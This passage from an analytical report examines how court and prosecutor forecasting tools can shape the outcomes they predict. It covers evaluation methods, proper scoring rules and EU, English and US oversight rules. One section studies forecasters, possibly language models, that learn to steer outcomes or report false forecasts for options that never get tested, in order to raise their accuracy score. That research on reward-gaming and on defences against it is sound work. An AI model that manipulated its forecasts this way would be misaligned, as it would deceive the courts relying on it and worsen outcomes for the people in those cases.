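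The stages also have to be far enough apart. If a second court gets the tool six months after the first, and cases take fourteen months, most cases that began in between will finish after both courts have it. The agency could compare early steps, such as how soon each court sets a trial date, but would learn little about the total length of a case.

An office can also compare people just above and just below a cut-off score. If it gives extra help to everyone below the cut-off, the two groups should otherwise be almost the same, so a jump in outcomes at that point is probably due to the help. This method, called regression discontinuity, needs no experiment, but it works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off.

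*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluates the state's Dropout Early Warning System. The system predicts each younger pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the pupil's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. State officials recommend that schools help the high-risk group first, with the aim of making those forecasts wrong.

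The system predicts well by the usual measures. Among about 215,000 pupils, nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group. These figures don't show how the labels affected graduation, because the groups already differed before they were labelled.

Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils within one percentage point of a cut-off between risk labels. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Farina and Perdomo cite the jump in graduation rates at the cut-off as an example of a discontinuous response. The labels may have helped, but both intervals include zero,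 so the jump could also be zero. It looks unlikely that the labels did large self-fulfilling harm to pupils near the cut-off.

The estimates are imprecise because the method discards most of the data. The comparison of moderate and high-risk labels used only 1,888 pupils. The method also can't show whether a label helps pupils far below the cut-off, who may need help most.

The system's AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that earlier work had predicted. This drop is not evidence that schools helped high-risk pupils graduate. Such help would be expected to lower the AUC, but models also often do worse on new data than their developers hoped.

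Perdomo and colleagues also describe a federal trial that, instead of using cut-offs, randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three states to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed. Many of the schools had struggled to implement the system.

Courts and prosecutors also use cut-offs. The Zacatecas office could compare files ranked just above and just below 300th, if it kept each week's scores. Displacement would still be a problem, since the file ranked 301st might lose the attention that the file ranked 300th gained. Such a comparison would work poorly at the five-day boundary in the Crown Court's new tiers, because lawyers can choose their estimates to put a case on the side they want.

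### Learning from logged forecasts

If an office has recorded its past forecasts, it might estimate their effect without a trial or cut-off. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, propose fitting a second model that predicts a case's outcome from its features and the forecast it received. The office could then use this model to make a kind of conditional forecast of what would happen if the same case got a different forecast.

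The effect of a forecast is hard to separate from the effects of a case's features, because most models always give the same forecast to cases with the same features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court forecasts 100 days per witness, and that cases do take 100 days per witness. Perhaps each witness adds 100 days and the forecast has no effect. Or perhaps each witness adds 50 days and each day in the forecast adds half a day. For a case with two witnesses, the first explanation gives 2 × 100 = 200 days and the second gives 2 × 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 200 days. Both explanations fit every case in the records, so collecting more such cases would not show which is right.

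They disagree only if the court departs from its formula. If it gave some two-witness cases a forecast of 250 days, those cases would take 200 days under the first explanation and 225 under the second. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove in general that records of such fixed forecasts can't reveal the effect of forecasting without further assumptions. They describe three situations in which the records can:

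- The forecasts contain some randomness, so similar cases sometimes get different ones. This needs the fewest assumptions. The court could add a small random number of days to each forecast, but the records would then support conclusions only about forecasts within that range.
- The forecasting model is more complicated than the real relationship between cases and outcomes. If the true effect of witnesses is a straight line and the model adds a curve, outcomes that follow the curve must be responding to the forecast. The office has to know that the true relationship is simpler, and it can't learn this from the same records.
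- The forecasts fall into categories, such as fast and slow, which creates jumps like those at the Wisconsin cut-offs. To draw conclusions about cases far from a jump, the office must assume that a given label has the same effect on every kind of case.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on American census records with simulated reactions to the forecasts. In each of the three situations, including the forecast as an input helped the second model predict what would happen under a new forecasting model. When none of them applied, including it made the predictions worse than leaving it out, so an office that didn't check for these situations could become more confident in less accurate predictions.

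The method also assumes that a forecast affects only its own case and doesn't change the features of later cases. Displacement violates the first assumption. The second fails in Zacatecas if listed files attract more of the activity the model relies on. Records are therefore most useful alongside an experiment, for instance to estimate the effect of a modest change to a model the office has already tested.

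### The records an office needs

All of these methods depend on information that an office can easily fail to keep. The office needs to record at least five items for each case, including those in a hold-out group.

| Record | What the office can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The forecast, with its date and the inputs behind it | Compare similar cases that had different forecasts |
| Who saw it, and when | Tell a forecast that staff followed from one that nobody read |
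| The action taken, such as the date set, days reserved or hours spent | Separate the effect of a late date from the features of the case |
| The outcome, including how the case ended | Tell a case that staff resolved from one that they shelved sooner |
| The version of the model | Tell a change in the model from a change in the cases |

An office can also use the model version to compare similar cases from before and after it replaced a model. Those cases may have received different forecasts, which provides some of the variation that a fixed formula lacks. The comparison is most reliable over a short period, before much else has changed.

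The action taken on a forecast is probably the hardest item to collect. Wisconsin kept its pupils' scores and tracked visits to the website that displayed them, so Perdomo and colleagues could limit their analysis to districts that logged on. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the scores while the system ran, from 2012 to 2023. If the labels did help, researchers can't tell from the records whether tutoring, counselling or something else was responsible.

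Courts have an advantage because their case management systems already store hearing dates and the number of days reserved. They would still need to record when an official read a forecast and decided to change nothing, since otherwise no one could tell a rejected forecast from an unread one.

For Zacatecas files that appear to have passed their time limit, Sobrino and colleagues plan to record whether staff confirm the expiry, archive the file, reopen it or continue the investigation, and how long the decision takes. They will also need accurate dates, because staff sometimes enter updates in batches and the recorded time of an event can be up to a week off. Since a new list comes out every week, work that a prosecutor did before a file was listed could appear in the records as a response to the list.

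## Does rewarding accuracy encourage a forecaster to steer the outcome?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a forecaster whose predictions affect events can become more accurate in two ways. It can predict the existing cases better (learning), or it can change the cases so that they are easier to predict (steering). A court choosing between two forecasting tools will probably want the more accurate one, and choosing by accuracy rewards both learning and steering. Whether a tool will steer depends on how its developers built it and how the court chooses between versions.

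### Accident, selection and choice

A fixed model can influence outcomes by accident, because its forecasts change what people do even though the model doesn't change in response. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, created an extreme case. They told 201 people that an AI system had predicted their choice in a game, which each person played five times. Players could take box B alone or take both boxes, A and B. Box A always held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if the prediction was that the player would take it alone, and nothing otherwise.

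In fact there was no predictive model. Some players always got the prediction "B alone" and the others always got "both". Over the five rounds, the accuracy of these arbitrary predictions rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent. A likely reason is that players in the "both" group kept finding box B empty and learned to take the certain dollar as well. The prediction came true because it changed the payoffs, much as a forecast that a case will be slow can come true because it leads to a late date.

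Retraining can also change outcomes, and when several forecasts are self-consistent, the starting point helps determine which one retraining reaches. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that ordinary retraining doesn't favour the more predictable of these forecasts. A drift towards predictable outcomes requires a further step, such as comparing several models in live use and keeping the most accurate.

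A more capable system could choose its forecast to influence the outcome. It would have to work out how people would respond to each possible forecast, then issue the one with the best expected score.

The court tools whose methods are public resemble the fixed model, with some risk of drift. Neither the classification models in Zacatecas nor the Kent police formula predicts how staff will react. The Zacatecas researchers also compared versions of their model on old records that no list could have affected, so the comparison rewarded only learning. If the office later chose between versions by how many listed files closed, it would reward steering too. The method behind the Crown Court pilot is not public.

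### Why honesty pays when a forecast has no influence

A scoring rule scores a forecaster on the stated probability and what then happens. The rule is proper if a forecaster with no influence over the outcome gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score.

The squared-error rule, also called the Brier score, is strictly proper. If a trial goes ahead, the error is the square of one minus the forecast, and if it doesn't, the error is the square of the forecast. Lower is better. The expected error has two parts:

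expected error = (forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

A forecast's expected squared error has two parts, the forecaster's own mistake and the unpredictability of the outcome. Suppose a trial has a 60 per cent chance of going ahead. An honest forecast of 60 per cent has an expected error of 0.24, all of it from unpredictability. A forecast of 95 per cent has the same 0.24 plus 0.1225 for the mistake, or about 0.36. The forecaster can't change the unpredictability, so the honest forecast has the lowest expected error.

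This argument fails when the forecast influences the outcome, because the forecaster can then change the second part as well. Suppose 60 per cent of such trials go ahead if the court announces 60 per cent, but 95 per cent go ahead if it announces 95 per cent, because everyone then prepares properly. Both forecasts are self-consistent, so neither contains a mistake. The expected error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the lower forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the higher one, so a forecaster rewarded for accuracy would choose 95 per cent.

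That would be good for the people in the case. But if an announcement of 5 per cent led everyone to stand down, so that only 5 per cent of trials went ahead, the forecast's expected error would also be 0.0475. The forecaster gains by making either outcome nearly certain, whether that is a trial or no trial.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the prediction. If the AI announced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run, the actual chance would match. Of these three forecasts, 60 per cent has the worst expected squared error. Under their formula for how readers react, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This slightly overstates the risk, since the actual chance becomes about 95 per cent, but its expected squared error is 0.054,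 compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 90 per cent.

They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every situation, even if people respond only weakly to forecasts and only one forecast is self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people respond, a forecast strictly between 0 and 100 per cent is almost never both honest and best-scoring.

The size of the distortion depends on the forecaster's influence. Take a trial for which 60 per cent is the only self-consistent forecast. If each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.3 of a point, the best-scoring forecast is 67.5 per cent and the true chance becomes about 62 per cent. If each extra point raises it by half a point, the best-scoring forecast is 100 per cent and the true chance becomes 80 per cent.

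To estimate the typical size of such errors, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear responses to the forecast and found the best-scoring forecast for 948 of them, abandoning the rest because the calculation took too long. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to one probability being seven points too high and another seven points too low. Because the responses were randomly generated, the simulation doesn't show how large the error would be in a court.

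If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can be designed to keep the error below any chosen tolerance. But for small tolerances, the rule must penalize mistakes at some probabilities vastly more than the same mistakes at others, which makes it impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can keep the error arbitrarily small in every case. A Crown Court trial has three possible outcomes: effective, cracked or ineffective. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

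### Can training find the incentive by itself?

These proofs assume a forecaster that knows how people will respond and tries to maximise its score. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training methods would lead a model to benefit from steering without anyone intending it.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best honest prediction was zero for both. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. The program could therefore reduce its later errors by making a larger one first.

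Programs trained the ordinary way, by adjusting their predictions after each result, almost never exploited this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to steer. The measure of success hadn't changed, but copies that happened to make their later predictions easier were less likely to be replaced.

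A second test used a game in which a program that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. The researchers set the programs to count only immediate reward, so they should never have cooperated. Population-based training, which adds an outer selection loop, again often led them to cooperate. A common method called Q-learning also kept cooperating in three of five runs without such a loop. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so the current action seemed to earn the reward that the previous one had produced.

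Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service whose recommendations changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than about 60 per cent accurate. The researchers also tried rotating programs between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each program's steering went to another. This largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

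A justice ministry could create a similar selection loop through ordinary purchasing. In the earlier example of random "fast" and "slow" labels, the way of using the labels that made them most accurate also closed the fewest cases. If several courts each tried a different way and the ministry expanded the one with the most accurate labels, it would spread the worst practice. A supplier paid by accuracy would have a reason to encourage that choice. This is an inference from the experiments, and nobody has reported it happening with a court tool.

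Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways steering could arise. A system might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Or it might learn to seek high scores from historical data, which it can't influence, and then use its influence once it has learned that people will act on its forecasts. Language models make this more relevant because researchers already train them as forecasters. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) studies the effect of changing the scoring rule used as the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same. A court that replaced its statistical model with such a language model would need to test for deliberate steering as well as accidental feedback.

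### Forecasting each possible date separately

A conditional forecast deals with influence by predicting the outcome of each action the office could take. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a simplified epidemic in which no single forecast can be right. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 per cent, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50 per cent is wrong because officials act on it, and any other forecast is wrong because they don't act.

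The conditional forecast is "many cases without distancing, few cases with it". Both halves are correct whatever officials do. The forecast still influences the decision, but once we know the decision, the forecast gives us no more information about the number of cases.

Boeken and colleagues call this property forecast-invariance. It holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Conversely, they prove that if the forecast can also affect the outcome in another way, and we know nothing more about how, we can't be sure that a correct conditional forecast exists.

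For a court, the action could be choosing between an early and a late hearing date. Suppose it has one early date and one late date to assign to two cases, one of which is the assault case from the opening example. The table gives invented forecasts of how many months each case will last.

| Case | Single forecast | With the early date | With the late date | Months saved by the early date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
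| Assault with two witnesses | 14 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| Fraud based on bank records | 11 | 9 | 12 | 3 |

If the court gives the early date to the case with the shorter single forecast, the fraud case takes nine months and the assault case takes 15, a total of 24. According to the conditional forecasts, the assault case would gain more from the early date, and giving it that date would reduce the total to 19 months. A judge might still have other reasons to put the fraud case first, but could see how much longer the assault case would then take.

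Each action has to be described in enough detail because, as Hudson notes, if an action leaves some choices open, the forecast can influence those choices instead. A listing officer who sees a poor forecast for the early date might still use that date but put the trial behind another one. The tool would therefore need separate forecasts for a firm early slot and for an early slot behind another trial. Each forecast also depends on the rest of the list staying much the same, because an early date is less useful if the court has promised too many of them.

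### The date nobody chooses

Conditional forecasts give a forecaster a new way to steer the outcome, because the court can check only the forecast for the date it chose. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm that also fits a hearing. Suppose a trial has a 50 per cent chance of going ahead on an early date and a 25 per cent chance on a late one. The court picks whichever date has the higher forecast.

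An honest forecaster reports a 50 per cent chance that the trial will go ahead on the early date and a 25 per cent chance for the late one. The court picks the early date, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20 per cent for the early date, the court picks the late one. The expected error falls to about 0.19, but the trial's chance of going ahead halves. The forecast for the late date is correct, and the false forecast for the early date is never tested because the court didn't choose that date.

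Occasionally choosing the other date at random would expose the lie, but the forecaster might still score better by lying. If the court takes the other date 10 per cent of the time, the expected error is about 0.24 for an honest forecaster and 0.20 for a dishonest one. The court must also give more weight to the results of the rarer choice, by dividing each error by the probability of the choice that led to it. The honest forecaster then has the lower expected error, about 0.44 compared with 0.53.

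Hudson objects that decision-makers often can't commit to bad options even occasionally, and that choosing them only very rarely requires a great deal of data. A judge could hardly give a child witness a distant trial date just to check a forecast. Choosing randomly between dates is easier to defend when the judge considers them equally acceptable.

Boeken and colleagues examine two other solutions. The first is for the court to reward the forecaster for the result, such as the trial going ahead, instead of for accuracy. The forecaster would then want the court to choose the early date, but could still exaggerate the chance of the trial going ahead on it. The court would also have to agree on a numerical value for each result, which is hard when speed, fairness and distress all matter. The second is for the court to estimate how unpredictable the outcomes were and subtract that from the error,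 so that the forecaster is scored only on their own mistakes. This removes the reward for steering towards predictable outcomes, but it doesn't penalise a false forecast for a date that the court never chooses.

Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how much more accurate it is than the other. Steering the court towards a more predictable date would then help both equally, so neither's score would improve. Suppose one forecaster reports 20 per cent for the early date, the other reports the true 50 per cent, and the court acts on the more hopeful forecast for each date. The court picks the early date, and the dishonest forecaster's expected error is 0.09 higher than the other's.

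Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, and designed the training to reward steering. Models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competitive training prevented this and could reverse it in models that had already learned to steer. The main proofs assume both forecasters know the true probabilities, and nobody has tried the method on court data.

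### Missing records and people who react

Even an honest forecaster needs evidence about both dates. If a court has always given late dates to assaults with disputed phone evidence, its records can't show how long such a case would take with an early date. A model could extrapolate from other assaults, but the "seven months" in the table would then depend on an untested assumption. As with the American civil cases, early dates would also look more effective than they are if judges had mainly given them to cases that would have been quick anyway.

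Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of fitting produces a correct conditional forecast if every date has some chance of being used, the other assumptions hold, the model is suitable, and there is enough data. Further retraining leaves that forecast unchanged. The court in the earlier waiting-time example, by contrast, needed ten rounds to get close. Experiments like those already described could supply the necessary variation in dates.

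Parties may also react to the forecast itself, which is a harder problem. Suppose the court tells both sides that the assault case will take 15 months if it is given a late date. The defence then puts off its preparation, and the case takes 17 months as a result. The forecast has affected the outcome other than through the date, so the assumption of forecast-invariance fails. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

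Keeping the number from the parties might not be enough, because people can react to knowing that a prediction exists. In another of Naito and Shirado's experiments, players chose once, without seeing the prediction. When they believed an AI had predicted their choice, 41 per cent gave up the guaranteed dollar, compared with 26 per cent when they believed a random wheel had filled the box. In hypothetical scenarios, including a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. These were online choices with small or imaginary stakes, and a defendant facing prison may behave differently. But a defendant who believes the court sets trial dates by predicting pleas could start to consider what a plea decision would lead the court to expect, even without seeing a forecast.

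## Who should oversee the feedback, and with what powers?

An overseer must be able to find out when a forecast changes the cases it is about, and act on it. That requires access to the records, authority to hide the forecast from some decision-makers, a say in how staff use it, and the power to switch it off. Rules in the European Union, England and Wales, and the United States give some of these powers to different bodies, but a scheduling forecast can fall outside many of the rules.

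### The European Union's duty on feedback loops

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, a category defined mainly by a system's purpose. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations". They must also take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops.

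This duty would apply to a court model that counted as high-risk and updated itself on new cases, if it wrongly predicted that assault cases with phone evidence would be slow and then learned from the delays its forecasts had caused. But a model that never updates can also delay a case, and in Zacatecas newly logged events could raise a file's next score without any retraining. It is unclear whether the duty covers a model that its developer refits once a year, because "continue to learn" might refer only to systems that update themselves while in use.

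The duty also concerns outputs that return to the system as inputs. If a forecast that a case will take a long time leads to a late trial date, and a witness moves abroad in the meantime, the harm occurs before any new record reaches the model. The duty is narrower still because it refers to biased outputs. A developer who looked for bias by comparing forecasts with results might find none if a forecast had caused the result it predicted.

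The Act's wider monitoring duty requires developers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their use. According to Recital 155, this helps developers deal with risks from systems that keep learning. But if they measure performance only by accuracy, monitoring could favour the worst practice, as it would have with the random "fast" and "slow" labels. The recital also exempts sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities, which under the Act include prosecutors, so the developer of a prosecutor's ranking tool might never learn what staff did with the list.

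### Is listing justice or administration?

These duties apply to a court's forecast only if it counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its justice category covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law "to a concrete set of facts". Recital 61 excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities" that don't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments.

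There is a good argument that listing is ancillary, since a forecast that a trial will need six days doesn't interpret evidence or law. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive. That list expressly includes systems that set priorities for emergency services, so lawmakers could have included priority-setting for courts too, but they didn't mention it.

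On the other side, a trial date can determine whether a witness still remembers the events, which clearly affects justice in an individual case. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework* (2026) describes listing as "an integral part of the judicial process" and more than a matter of administrative convenience. English judges don't interpret EU law for the Union, but their view is relevant because they know how listing affects cases.

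The argument that listing is more than ancillary seems stronger, but a tool that isn't ancillary must still fit the justice category itself, because a recital can help courts interpret an article but can't add to it. A tool that recommended a priority tier probably would fit, since it would assess facts such as a witness's vulnerability against legal criteria, while one that only forecast trial length probably wouldn't. According to the Judiciary of England and Wales, Sir Brian Leveson recommended designing England's listing framework so that it could readily become a digital tool, with an objective weight for each factor.

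Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), a developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting such a tool into parts. Several components that together influence an individual decision count as one system, so a duration forecast that fed a priority recommendation would be classified with it. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose either. Developers can claim an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, and requiring human involvement isn't enough to qualify for it. The guidelines are provisional and aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

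A developer who claims the exemption must document the reasons and register the system in an EU database, but one who concludes that a tool was never in a high-risk category doesn't have to register it. So if courts' duration forecasts fall outside Annex III, the public may not find them in that database.

### Duties that start in 2027 or later

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A high-risk system that a court starts using before then is generally exempt from them unless its design changes significantly. Developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A court that introduced such a tool in January 2027 could therefore use it, without changing its design, for more than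 three and a half years before Article 15(4) applied.

The same amendment gives offices a new power to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias, even in systems that aren't high-risk. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. But it doesn't require anyone to look for bias, and a forecast of delay can cause delay without treating ethnic groups differently.

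The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. It could use the template to ask developers for records of what staff did after seeing a forecast. National authorities will do most of the enforcement for justice systems, and the Act forbids them to affect judicial independence. An authority probably could not tell a judge which trial to hear first, though it might be able to make a developer correct a tool.

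### Judges' control of listing in England and Wales

The EU's Act doesn't govern English courts, where listing is a judicial function. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 2)* (2026) makes the Resident Judge at each Crown Court centre responsible for listing. Presiding Judges supervise regions (circuits) and can step in when a centre can't resolve a problem, under the Judiciary's *National Listing Framework (Guidance No. 3)* (2026). The Senior Presiding Judge supervises the Presiding Judges.

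Some existing duties could expose feedback even though they don't mention AI. In its practice direction, the Judiciary of England and Wales requires courts to monitor ineffective trials and address any systemic causes. Listing officers should tell the Resident Judge if courts repeatedly fail to reach trials of a particular type. If a tool kept giving weak slots to trials that needed interpreters, someone might notice the pattern. To trace it to the tool, they would also need a record of what the tool had predicted before each trial got its slot. The Senior Presiding Judge can issue directions on collecting and using structured listing data, and could perhaps use that power to require such a record.

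The courts service has made more general promises. Sackman told Parliament that any wider use of the tools would follow HMCTS's Responsible AI principles and include robust processes for identifying, challenging and correcting errors. These processes would catch a forecast of two days for a trial that took eight, but they could miss a forecast of failure that caused a trial to fail, because it would look correct. The minister also said that lessons from the pilots would determine which safeguards a wider system needed, so the pilots must measure feedback for those safeguards to address it.

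The Judiciary of England and Wales says criminal justice agencies have separately agreed that AI needs strong guardrails and transparency, and that it must assist human decision-making, not replace it. Under the UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government bodies already publish descriptions of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Neither Sackman's answer on safeguards nor the judiciary's July response mentions a record for the listing tool, though one may exist. A good record would at least describe the tool's purpose, data and role in the decision.

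Each of the 77 Crown Court centres must publish a Court Listing Plan, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *New Practice Direction on Listing will support criminal courts to prioritise cases*. The deadline is the start of July 2027, nine months after the framework took effect. Plans must describe local listing initiatives, so there is a strong case for Preston and Isleworth to include the tool in theirs if they are still using it.

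### American rules for agencies

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget set requirements for "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact and monitor them for adverse effects. They must also provide human oversight and a way for affected people to appeal. The monitoring duty is better suited to feedback than Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, because it applies whether or not a system keeps learning.

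The memorandum covers executive agencies, so it can apply to immigration courts, which are part of the Department of Justice, but not to federal trial courts, state courts such as those in Dane County, or local prosecutors. An agency could also argue that a scheduling forecast is only one consideration and so isn't a "principal basis" for any decision. As in the EU, the strongest protections could then depend on whether setting a date counts as a serious decision.

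The Administrative Conference of the United States advises federal agencies on procedure but can't compel them. Its 2020 statement, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that staff might hand too much responsibility to AI systems and fail to notice unreliable results. Feedback makes such results harder to notice, because even attentive staff may see nothing unusual.

### What a human reviewer can't see

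Suppose a tool gives each of 40 trials a 30 per cent chance of going ahead, and over a year a listing officer puts them all in weak slots. Twenty would have gone ahead in firm slots, but only 12 do in weak ones. The officer compares the forecasts with the results and finds that they match exactly.

An officer who disagreed with the tool in four of those cases, and gave them firm slots, would expect about two to go ahead instead of one. That difference is too small to learn from. By a standard calculation, it takes about 90 trials with firm slots and 90 without to reliably distinguish a rate of 30 per cent from one of 50 per cent. At four a year, the officer would need more than 22 years. If officers at all 77 centres did the same, the courts together would have enough trials in less than four months. The comparison would be valid only if the officers chose the trials at random, because if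 they gave firm slots to the most promising ones, more of those would go ahead for that reason alone.

Officers would also have a reason to stop disagreeing with the tool. In this example, following it seems right 70 per cent of the time, while overriding it seems right only half the time. When a trial fails in a weak slot, another trial can use the courtroom, but when it fails in a firm slot, the courtroom may stand empty and the officer may get the blame. The EU's Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. That awareness wouldn't help here, because the officer's trust in the tool would be a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

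Human review is still useful for catching mistakes in individual cases. A listing officer who learns that a missing report arrived yesterday can disregard the forecast immediately. The Judiciary of England and Wales tells officers not to treat a possible early resolution as certain without clear and reliable information, which is sensible advice for any prediction. Detecting feedback, however, requires someone who can compare many cases and withhold some forecasts.

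### Seven duties

The table lists seven duties for an office whose forecasts affect people's cases, using the Crown Court as the example. Courts already have a starting point for most of these duties.

| Duty | Starting point in English courts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Name an owner | The Resident Judge is responsible for listing | Someone who sees every centre and can suspend the tool |
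| State the expected effects in advance | Listing plans must describe local initiatives | An account of who is likely to wait longer |
| Keep a hold-out group | No equivalent in the listing rules | Cases or centres chosen at random to do without the forecast |
| Publish results | Ministers expect to publish an evaluation if the project continues | A commitment to a date and to measures of feedback |
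| Limit how long a case can be passed over | Unexpected delay counts towards priority | A fixed point at which a judge must look again |
| Let parties challenge a date | They can apply to a judge to change it | Notice that a forecast influenced it |
| Set a stopping rule | Local schemes in magistrates' courts must last only as long as necessary | Thresholds agreed before the tool goes live |

The Senior Presiding Judge would be a suitable person to oversee the feedback in the Crown Court, with HMCTS responsible for the records and the software. A Resident Judge usually sees too few cases to detect the feedback. HMCTS sees them all, but it is an agency of the Ministry of Justice and is developing the tool, so it would be judging its own work. A prosecutor's office has no equivalent judicial hierarchy, so it could give the role to a senior official outside the team that built the model and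 have an outside body check the results.

Judges might object to this oversight, and it would threaten their independence if a regulator could order a judge to list a particular case late for an experiment. Under the arrangement proposed here, judges would supervise the tool, and any judge could depart from its forecast. The evaluation would randomise whether staff saw the forecast, but wouldn't set the hearing date. Leaving the tool without judicial supervision could be a greater threat to independence, because a government agency's software would then influence which cases judges hear first.

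The owner's statement of expected effects should describe what staff will do differently, which cases should benefit and which will probably wait longer. It should also describe current practice as a baseline. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) use the example of a prosecutor's case-ranking tool to argue that an organisation should judge a model by its effects compared with current practice, and that the people with a stake in the decision, not technicians, should choose the model's goals. They also observe that many organisations resist describing their current practice because it is often embarrassing once others can see it.

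A hold-out group can show, on average, what would have happened without the model, even while the model is in use. Some reject such comparisons because nobody can observe what would have happened, but that is true only of each single case that received a forecast.

### Fairness and cost

People in a hold-out group might reasonably complain that the court was denying them a useful tool for the sake of research. That complaint is weaker while nobody knows whether the tool helps, and the ordinary listing rules, including the priority for vulnerable people, would still protect them. The court could let staff see a forecast in any case where a judge found an urgent need for it, provided it recorded the exception and still counted the case in its original group. Once the evidence showed a clear benefit, withholding forecasts from a large group would be harder to justify, and the court could keep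 a much smaller group for monitoring.

Small offices can fairly object to the cost, because keeping the records takes staff time and a proper evaluation needs specialists. Courts can share the cost by using one national evaluation instead of 77 local ones. They can also match the effort to the risk. *When Predictions Shape Reality* proposes a matrix for this, based on how strongly a prediction influences its outcome and how serious the consequences are. A forecast that only helps staff choose between similar courtrooms might need just a log, while one that affects when a child gives evidence should meet all seven duties.

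An office should publish its report on a fixed date, so that it can't wait for a quarter with good results. The report should include the number of cases that did worse as well as the average effect. It should give totals for whole centres or groups of cases, since ranking individual judges would encourage them to avoid difficult work.

### How long can a court pass over a case?

A limit on waiting protects people even if the evaluation is slow or inconclusive. The court could count a case as passed over each time a later arrival in the same tier gets an earlier trial date, using information already in its diary. After the third time, for example, a judge would have to review the case and either bring it forward or give a reason for not doing so.

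The practice direction counts unexpected delay towards priority, but it sets no such limit. Custody time limits are stricter. When a defendant is in prison awaiting trial, the court must try to hold the trial within the limit, although it can extend the limit. A similar limit for everyone else could require a review instead of a trial.

Staff could get around a time limit by making a trivial entry on a file to restart it. The limit should therefore run from the day the case arrived, and only a decision with reasons should satisfy it.

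A badly overloaded office may struggle to keep to a limit. If the Zacatecas prosecutor's office reviewed each of its roughly 55,000 older files once a year, it would have to review 1,058 a week, more than three times the number on its priority list. At ten minutes a file, that would take about 176 hours a week, the work of four or five full-time staff. The office might reasonably start with the files closest to their legal time limits. If it still couldn't keep up, it would at least have to tell the public how many files nobody had looked at, a number that a list of promising cases does not include.

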